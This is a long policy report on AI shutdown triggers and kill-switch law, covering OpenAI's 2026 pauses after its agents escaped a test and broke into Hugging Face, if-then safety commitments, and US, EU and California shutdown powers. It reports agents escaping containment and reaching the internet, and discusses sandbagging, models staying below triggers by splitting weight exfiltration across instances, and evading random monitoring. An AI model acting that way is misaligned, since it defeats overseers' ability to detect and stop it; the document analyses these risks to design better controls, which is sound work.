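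On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for customers. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. If the pause had already ended when OpenAI announced it, it began by 4 August, about two weeks after the company learned that its agents were responsible for the attack.

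Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after the 20 July discovery, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI itself wrote the requirements and decided when to restart. Customers lost nothing they already had, though they may have received Astra later.

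OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, which covered training as well as its most capable models' use of tools. It tied the resumption of training to additional safeguards rather than a date. Stopping tool use has a more immediate effect than stopping training, because a model without tools can write answers but can't run programs or change anything on another computer.

### The response times compared

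The table sets out the four cases with usable dates. "First stop" is OpenAI's interruption of its tests in early July, before the attack.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | OpenAI's first stop, July | OpenAI's research model, July | OpenAI's training pause, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | Agents' activity on an internal server | The attack on Hugging Face | The attack, and Astra's hacking ability |
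| Event to detection | Undated | 1 day | 8 days | 8 days (same attack) |
| Detection to decision | Undated, but the order came 3 days after launch | 8 days | 1 day | Probably about 2 weeks or less |
| Decision to shutoff | 4 hours 38 minutes for one tested account | Same day | 3 days for most work, 9 for the last reported version | Undated |
| What stayed on | All older Claude models | The models and OpenAI's products | GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's other products | Smaller training runs, tests and products |
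| Time to restoration | 14 days for some Mythos 5 users, 19 for Fable 5 | 2 days | Moved to restricted storage | 2 weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |

OpenAI took longer to notice and interpret its agents' conduct than to begin stopping it. In the earlier example, where the lead time averages ten days, a response that takes 4 hours and 38 minutes has about a 98% chance of finishing in time. Counting from Fable 5's launch, to allow for the steps before the order, lowers this to about 73%. A response that takes 23 days, as OpenAI's did from the alert of 27 June, has about a 10% chance. If the lead time averages only 12 hours, even the June shutoff has only about a 68% chance, and any response that depends on a week of investigation has little chance.

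These probabilities make the June response look better than it should, because Fable 5 had not defected and customers had no reason to doubt the older models. The July response dealt with agents that were breaking into systems, but no customer used the model OpenAI was stopping. If a model defected after a year on the market, the developer would have to trace the conduct to its own model, as OpenAI did, and then withdraw it through every reseller, as Anthropic did, from customers who had had much longer than three days to build their work around it.

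## Can the trigger for a shutdown be fixed in advance?

When OpenAI's staff received an alert about their agents on 27 June, they had to decide whether it mattered, and they let the test continue. A trigger lets the people in charge make that decision earlier and more calmly, by agreeing on the response to a certain event before it happens. Stock exchanges and aid agencies already use triggers. AI developers have tried them since 2023 with mixed results, partly because they chose events that are hard to observe and responses that are very expensive.

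### Why bind oneself

On the day of an incident, a shutdown is certain to cause immediate losses, while the harm it would prevent is only possible. The person deciding may also have to answer for the lost revenue. A rule that everyone thought sensible when it was written can therefore look like an overreaction during an incident.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom to choose. For example, a buyer who cannot pay more than a certain price may get a better deal than one who can. He later applied the idea to self-control, using the example of someone who puts an alarm clock across the room so that they have to get up to turn it off. Writers on AI policy prefer the example of Odysseus, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without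 steering towards them.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a further reason in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that picks the best action at each moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule, because people anticipate its choices. For example, a government may prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it does best to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build. If the government could commit to never protecting the houses, nobody would build them.

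Something similar can happen with a model. If customers believe that the developer will shut it down whenever a stated event occurs, they keep a fallback, and a shutdown does 10 units of harm on the scale used earlier, where a correlated defection does 100. If they expect the developer to find a reason not to act, they don't pay for a fallback, and a shutdown does 30 units of harm. Suppose a warning then puts the chance of a correlated defection at 30%. A shutdown that works 80% of the time would prevent 24 units of harm on average, so the developer should shut the model down if customers have fallbacks, but not if they don't. The customers who doubted the developer turn out to be right, because their lack of fallbacks made the shutdown too harmful to be worthwhile.

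The benefit depends on customers believing that the company will follow the rule, and a policy it can repeal whenever it likes does little to bind it.

### A trigger for copied weights

A usable trigger has six parts. The table shows what tends to go wrong when each part is missing, and gives a hypothetical rule for an agent that copies its own weights.

| Part | What goes wrong without it | Example rule |
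|---|---|---|
| Observable event | Staff argue about what the agent intended | An agent's account sends data from the weights store to a destination that is not on an approved list |
| Threshold | Staff react to every stray transfer, or to none | Over the past 30 days, all instances together have sent more than 1% of the file's size, and two of three separate records show it |
| Default action | The meeting takes longer than the copying | Software immediately ends the agent's sessions, revokes its credentials and disconnects the store. An hour later, the developer withdraws that version everywhere |
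| Named decider | Everyone assumes that someone else is deciding | The incident lead on duty and a named deputy, neither of whom works for the team that sells the model. Either can widen the response alone, but cancelling the withdrawal takes both |
| Time limit | Delay becomes the decision | If the two have not cancelled the withdrawal within the hour, it goes ahead |
| Condition for restarting | Customers' complaints set the date | The developer has explained the copying in writing, accounted for every copy, and replayed the incident 3,000 times on the version it wants to restart without a repeat. An outside reviewer confirms this |

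The three records could be the store's access log, the network's traffic counters and a log of the agent's actions, all stored where the agent has no write access. With no repeats in 3,000 replays, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true repeat rate is below 0.1%.

In the innocent case mentioned earlier, an agent copies the weights by accident while backing up a server. If the file is one terabyte, the software stops the agent after ten gigabytes. The lead and the deputy find the request for a backup, cancel the withdrawal and add the server to the approved list. The false alarm has interrupted a backup and woken them. If they find no such request, or cannot be reached, the withdrawal goes ahead.

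The first steps can begin before anyone establishes whether the agent acted in earnest. The rule would also stop an agent whose password had been stolen, and that agent needs stopping too. Motive matters later, when someone has to decide whether other versions are suspect.

Under a similar rule about unauthorised internet access, OpenAI would have had to explain what the agents were doing before letting its hacking test continue in June or resuming it in July.

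A rule like this covers only events that somebody anticipated. An agent that steals customers' passwords would not trip the rule about weights, so a developer needs several triggers, and their false alarms add up. Ten triggers that each go off wrongly in 0.1% of weeks produce a false alarm in about 1% of weeks.

### The price of false alarms

If a trigger has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year is about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²). After one or two needless shutdowns, the developer's managers would probably weaken the rule.

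Requiring two independent signals greatly reduces the risk of a needless shutdown. If each signal gives a false alarm in 1% of weeks, both do so in the same week 0.01% of the time, and the yearly chance of a needless shutdown falls to about 0.5%. But if each signal catches a real defection 80% of the time, both catch it only 64% of the time. Adding a third signal and requiring any two of the three recovers the lost detection and keeps most of the protection against false alarms.

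The table shows the value of each rule, calculated with the earlier formula, assuming a 10% chance that a correlated defection is coming within the year and a response that works 80% of the time. The calculation counts at most one needless shutdown a year.

| Rule | Needless shutdown in a year | Real defection caught | Value if a shutdown costs 10 | Value if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 41% | 80% | 1.9 | 5.5 |
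| Two signals, both required | 0.5% | 64% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Three signals, any two | 1.5% | 90% | 6.1 | 7.0 |

Requiring a second signal more than doubles the value of the trigger when a shutdown would cause large losses. If the losses would be small, one signal is better than two, because a missed defection does far more harm than a needless stop. Developers can use both rules by letting a single signal stop one agent and requiring two to withdraw the model.

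The calculation assumes the signals are independent. If two monitors run on the same model or read the same log, one glitch can set off both. When half of the false alarms have a shared cause, the yearly chance of a needless shutdown under the two-signal rule rises from 0.5% to about 23%.

A strict restart condition also makes a false alarm more disruptive. Three thousand replays and an outside review could take a week, so the rule needs a faster way to restart when staff can show a harmless cause, as with the backup. A developer in a hurry is most likely to abuse this exception.

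### If-then commitments

AI developers began writing triggers into their safety policies in 2023. The research organisation METR proposed the idea, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop it, described its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay release or further development until they are. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire and suggests a buffer, so that the protections are required once tests show that a model is getting close to it.

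Fixing the trigger in advance appealed to people who disagreed about the danger. Someone who expected dangerous models soon would see strong protections soon, and someone who did not would expect to pay for little more than testing. The weak point was the testing, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they could make a weapon. Developers use easier tests instead. A model that fails them is probably harmless, but one that passes may be harmless too.

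Twelve companies had published policies of this type by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The wording varies a good deal:

- OpenAI would halt development of a model at its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
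- Meta would stop developing a model that made a catastrophic attack possible if it could not reduce the risk.
- Microsoft would pause development and deployment until its protections had caught up with the risk.
- xAI set numbers. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.
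- Nvidia mentioned mechanisms to pause development "when necessary".

xAI's figures show that a precise threshold can still be a weak one, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. The halting clauses that METR collected contain no deadlines. Most also concern models that a company has yet to release. Anthropic's policy at the time had the clearest promise to withdraw a model already in service. If the company could not protect such a model adequately, even with interim measures, it would remove it and substitute a less capable one, which amounts to a withdrawal and a rollback.

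Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%. Several of the faults they found would leave a shutdown trigger incomplete. Companies wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, defined risk with words such as "severe" that nobody can measure, and left it unclear who could make or veto the decision. The scores measure written policies, so a firm with a vague policy might still act well, but outsiders could not predict whether it would.

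These triggers mostly concern what a model can do, but a trigger for an early defection has to concern what a model has done, which the policies cover much less. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were mostly descriptions of future research.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic soon replaced the highest-scoring policy. The new version, adopted on 24 February 2026, no longer committed the company to pausing whenever its safeguards fell short. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

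- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly, and policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Requirements beyond one company's reach.** The protections for the most capable models might need help from governments. Defence against the best-equipped state hackers was one example.

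The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes narrower commitments. The company will delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are worse. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause. The institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

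Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, led the revision and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. As he describes the old policy, the people who would pay for a shutdown also judged whether its trigger had been met. If staff had declared a model to be over one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause unilaterally, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the capability. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He adds that rigid commitments can bind a company to the wrong action when circumstances change, and that the original policy always allowed for revision.

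Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise shortly before keeping it would have required a sacrifice. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said the policy was binding. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a related complaint about the whole field. It suggests that someone writing triggers in 2020 might have called for a halt if an AI deceived people or broke out of containment in a toy example. Both have since happened, and the essay argues that developers should act as though they had made those promises. One could also conclude that people in 2020 would have chosen their triggers badly, since the same list includes "some degree of agentic capabilities",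 a test that today's ordinary office software would meet.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for a pause in developing new models, since total risk may not fall if one company stops and its rivals carry on. It barely applies to a shutdown after a defection, because stopping a model that is attacking people prevents harm whatever competitors do. A defection is also easier to observe than a dangerous capability, because a log can show that an agent copied a file but not that a model could help make a weapon. And the developer would withdraw only one version, perhaps for weeks, while Karnofsky feared a pause of years. The failure of the pledge to pause is therefore a poor reason to reject triggers based on conduct, though it is a good reason not to leave the decision solely to the company that bears the cost.

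### What OpenAI says now

OpenAI set a fixed threshold for hacking, its Critical level, which covers a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, it declared that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. Its policy required a halt only until it had specified safeguards, and by then it had written new ones. The trigger probably contributed to the earlier slowdown, but OpenAI judged both whether the model had crossed the line and whether the safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was also revising its framework after Astra came close to the threshold.

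The restart condition for the September pause was even vaguer. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*), but outsiders can't check whether the company is confident.

By November, OpenAI had stricter procedures. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Training now takes place without internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and research systems cut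 off the model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

This comes close to a complete trigger, with an observable event, a threshold of any contact, and a default action that takes effect without waiting for anyone. Detection has also become faster. In September, a model in training used a fault in the network's address system to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI designed the system after studying the July incident. All the figures come from OpenAI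 and apply to its own research systems, where a stop does not inconvenience customers.

OpenAI now wants thresholds that bind its competitors too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity gives a number, which the older thresholds lacked. But, as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges, it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

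### Stock-market circuit breakers

The best-known triggers in regular use are the circuit breakers of US stock markets, which exchanges introduced after the crash of October 1987. When the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, all US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 pm or later. At 20% they close for the day. Nobody has to decide when to stop trading or when to resume it, because the rules set both in advance.

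In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% limit stopped trading four times, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index kept falling after three of the four halts and ended the 16th down 12%, but it never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can observe the same days without the halts. It is clearer that the mechanism halted trading at every exchange each time the limit was reached, when many people would have wanted an exception.

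The exchanges also had to revise their thresholds. They first set the limits in points of the Dow Jones index, so the same number of points represented a smaller fall as the index rose. In October 1997, the rule closed the market early when the index had dropped only about 7%. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year, and lowered the percentages after the sudden crash of May 2010 failed to set off a halt. AI thresholds will also go out of date. The exchanges made their changes between crises, through a public process with a regulator's approval, which gives some protection against the convenient revisions that Anthropic's critics complain about.

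Trading halts are easier to automate than model shutdowns because everyone agrees on the level of the stock index and a needless halt lasts only 15 minutes. The closest equivalent for AI would be a short, automatic suspension of an agent's access to its tools, which a developer could trigger often without much disruption.

### Aid released on a forecast

Aid agencies use triggers when waiting for certainty would make the help late. For Bangladesh in 2020, the United Nations agreed in advance on a forecast, a sum of money and a list of actions. The trigger had two stages. If a global model gave more than a 50% chance of very high flow on the Jamuna river about ten days ahead, the agencies would get ready. If the national forecasting centre then predicted, about five days ahead, that the water would pass the danger level by 0.85 metres, the UN would release the money. Both forecasts came in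 July, and the UN's emergency fund released about $5.2 million.

With part of that money, the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households, mostly before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues surveyed households about three months later for *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021). Those that received the money were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. They had also lost fewer assets and borrowed less on bad terms. The payments weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The main comparison was with households that received nothing, so it doesn't show how much better early cash is than the same cash later.

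The design is the useful part for a model shutdown. The agencies used the less certain forecast only for cheap steps, such as checking lists of recipients, and waited for the more certain one before spending. A developer could similarly respond to one weak signal by warning its resellers and testing the fallback, which would shorten the withdrawal if a second signal came and do little harm if it did not. False alarms do less harm in aid, though. If the flood had not come, the money would still have reached poor families, whereas a needless shutdown benefits hardly anyone.

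### A model that knows the rule

A model may know the trigger for a shutdown and stay just below it. Its training data could include the developer's published policy, and an agent working inside the company might find the monitoring code. Anthropic's own policy accounts for the possibility that models will be increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

This objection is serious for triggers based on capability. A model that deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, avoids the safeguards without losing any capability.

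A model can stay below a trigger based on conduct only by holding back from that conduct. Under the example rule, a model that knew the limit and was trying to copy out its own weights could send at most 1% of the file every 30 days, so copying the whole file would take more than eight years. But if the rule counted each instance separately, a little over a hundred instances could each send just under 1% and finish in a day.

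The constraint also covers only the conduct that the rule names. A model that can't copy its weights might persuade an employee to copy them, or do damage with access that customers have already granted. People may also trust a model that stays below every threshold, and give it more access until it can do serious harm in a single step. Thresholds therefore have to tighten as a model's access grows.

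Secrecy can help catch a theft. Suppose a theft takes ten steps and the developer monitors a fifth of all steps, chosen at random. A model that doesn't know which steps are monitored has about an 11% chance of finishing unseen. But customers prepare only for a shutdown they expect, so secret rules lose the advantage that Kydland and Prescott described. The developer could sensibly publish the default action, who decides and the restart condition, and show the detectors only to an outside auditor.

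A trigger known in advance may also hasten what it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. Many observers blamed traders who, after the first limit was reached, rushed to sell before the market closed. The limits in American circuit breakers are further apart, which may be why traders did not rush to sell in the same way in March 2020.

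The copies of a model could face the same incentive. If they learn that one of them has set off the trigger, any others that plan to defect have a reason to act before they are withdrawn. The example rule has this weakness because the hour that protects customers from a false alarm also gives the other copies time to act. The developer could reduce the danger by cutting off every copy's access to tools during that hour while still letting the model answer questions.

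## Who may order a shutdown, under existing and proposed law?

When a company sets its own conditions for a shutdown, it also decides whether they have been met and whether to make an exception. A law can give those decisions to someone else. The European Commission has had such a power over general-purpose models since August 2026. Congress has not given US officials a power designed for this purpose, so in June the Commerce Department relied on export controls. Lawmakers in Washington and officials in California have since proposed more direct powers, but none had become law by mid-November.

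### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill covers an AI system if its developer used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, offers the system to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

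A covered company would have to be able to stop the model answering requests, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
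- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Events during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during other structured testing do not count.

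Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would decide whether to order a shutdown, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. After determining that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, and warn users where practicable.

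Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so a $20 million daily fine would be ruinous. A company earning $50 billion a year could leave the model on and pay at most about 15% of its daily revenue in fines. The government could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

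A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. But the bill has no procedure for restarting a model, and orders have no end date. A company that found the cause of a defection in the second week would have missed the deadline for reconsideration, so it could resume service only if the secretary chose to lift the order or a court ruled in its favor.

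### An early defection under the bill

In the earlier example, the bank's agent stole the payment system's login keys. Nobody has died, and the loss is small if the bank changes the keys quickly. The secretary could probably still issue an order, because the thresholds for deaths and damage apply to only one of the four kinds of incident. An agent that collects keys it does not need is arguably pursuing a goal that neither the bank nor the developer intended, and a payment system is a high-stakes setting. If the agent also deleted the log of its actions, the secretary would have a second ground for an order.

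The government would not need to prove that the agent acted in earnest. An agent following instructions planted by an attacker would also be pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. An agent that misread its instructions is a harder case, because it may have been pursuing the intended goal badly.

Officials might not hear about the theft in time, though. The bank would have no duty to report it, because the bank does not sell access to the model, and the developer would have 15 days to report it after finding out. If the lead time averages ten days, as in the earlier calculations, there is about a 22% chance that it lasts 15 days.

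The proportionality requirement could also limit the order. The theft of one bank's keys seems to justify closing only one account. The reason to withdraw the model everywhere is the danger from its other copies, but the bill measures proportionality against the incident that occurred. The secretary could argue that the shared weights are part of the incident's "nature", though the developer would dispute this. Congress could settle the question by telling officials to consider other copies of the model.

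The bill fits the real incidents of 2026 less well than this invented one. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the June and July episodes. But the June evidence came from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards, which looks like structured testing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. Officials could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's systems, but OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was structured testing.

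The research model behind most of July's activity had no customers, so the bill may not cover it. A new public model could also fall outside the bill if the $500 million has to come from that model alone, since a model released this year earned nothing last year. The secretary could close both gaps, because the bill requires annual updates to the definitions of covered companies and systems, but only Congress could narrow the exclusion for tests.

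### The other federal bills

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to build a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Paul feared an open-ended mandate would affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Kennedy admits his bill is imperfect but considers it necessary, according to *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill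 To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* in The New York Sun.

Paul's objection has less force against H.R. 9917, whose two thresholds would exclude nearly every maker of medical software. Kennedy's bill would help if a company had never built the means to stop its model, but not if it had the means and was reluctant to use them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a third bill, the Frontier Act, in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That standard would be hard to meet after a single theft of passwords. A power over development also may not cover copies that customers already use.

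None of the three bills was close to passing in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect the pending AI bills to move, and the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

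### California's two attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The requirement covered training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies held by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

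Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, returned to the idea with an executive order on 18 September 2026. The order gave two state agencies until 16 November to advise whether California should require a kill switch, and independent testers would have to keep confirming that the switch worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Newsom said he was acting because the federal government had failed to.

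Besides a duty to build a switch, the agencies' report recommended letting state officials order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would apply at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power is for cases where a company refuses to act.

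This proposal suits an early defection better than H.R. 9917 does, because a "serious risk" of losing control can include what other copies may do next. The agencies would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If the lead time averages ten days, the shorter deadline raises the chance that a report arrives in time from 22% to 82%.

| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | What must happen first | Position in late 2026 |
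|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident outside testing | In the House, no vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Frontier Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | In the House, no vote |
| California's SB 1047 | The company | Conditions in its own safety plan | Vetoed in 2024 |
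| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Awaiting a bill |

Newsom endorsed the recommendations on 18 November, in a statement that Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reprints. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto a bill.

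### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that the provider of a general-purpose model (the company that puts it on the EU market) restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. American lawmakers are still debating a similar one. A provider that refuses the Commission's request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

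No deaths or damage need to have occurred. The Commission can also request safety measures short of withdrawal, but only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, although the Commission would still have to show that its request was necessary. The theft of the bank's keys could therefore justify a withdrawal request in principle, if officials could show that the model itself was at fault.

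The usual procedure is slow for an emergency. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A provider also normally has at least ten working days to respond, under a rule the Act borrows from EU product law. With a lead time averaging ten days, waiting two weeks leaves only about a 25% chance of acting in time. Officials can skip the wait in urgent cases, and would need to do so after a defection.

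The Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what a provider would have to do to recall a *model* whose weights customers hold. The power applies only to models on the EU market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model.

### The export-control order

The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June was the first use of US export controls against a deployed model, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. He thinks the export regulations plausibly authorize the order, but that it is unsettled whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an "export".

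The argument against the order is that nothing subject to export controls leaves the country. A customer abroad sends a request and receives text, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department itself advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet did not fall under the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

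The government can reply that a model's answers may be technology. If a foreign user asks for a program that breaks into a network and the model writes it, software has crossed the border. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But this argument supports controls on dangerous answers better than controls on every answer, since most answers contain nothing sensitive.

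The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the facts. The government said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the safeguards in a way that enabled a cyberweapon. Anthropic called it a narrow weakness that regulators already knew about and that rival models shared. Rozenshtein complains that no independent technical standard or process existed to settle the dispute. A court might not have settled it either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

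Export controls would be a poor tool against a defecting model even if they were clearly lawful. The June order barred only foreign nationals, so a company that found a way to check nationality could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. Export law restricts who may receive a technology, but a defecting model is dangerous because of what it does, whoever is using it.

### Britain's refusal

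The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline is part of a remark about superintelligences from the United States. The remark could mean that British companies would fall behind, or that a British switch could not stop a dangerous American model.

On the first reading, the argument is about limits on developing AI, and a power to stop a model after a defection need not slow development much. On the second, it is mostly right, because a British order could not shut down an American developer's servers. But it could require British banks and hospitals to disconnect the model, which would matter if the harm depended on access they had given it. Without such a power, Britain depends on decisions in Washington, as it did in June, when a US order also cut off British customers.

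### The developer's conflict of interest

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch and when doing so would be justified. The simplest answer is the developer, which has the logs, the server controls and the staff who understand the model. OpenAI began stopping its agents within hours of learning, on 20 July, that they were responsible for the attack. An official would have needed OpenAI's help to do the same.

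However, a developer may bear much of the cost of a shutdown and little of the harm it prevents. With the earlier figures, a shutdown that costs 10 is worthwhile once the chance of a correlated defection is above 12.5%. A developer that paid the whole cost but bore only a fifth of the harm would wait until the chance was above 62.5%. If customers bore most of the shutdown's cost, the developer's threshold would be closer to 12.5%.

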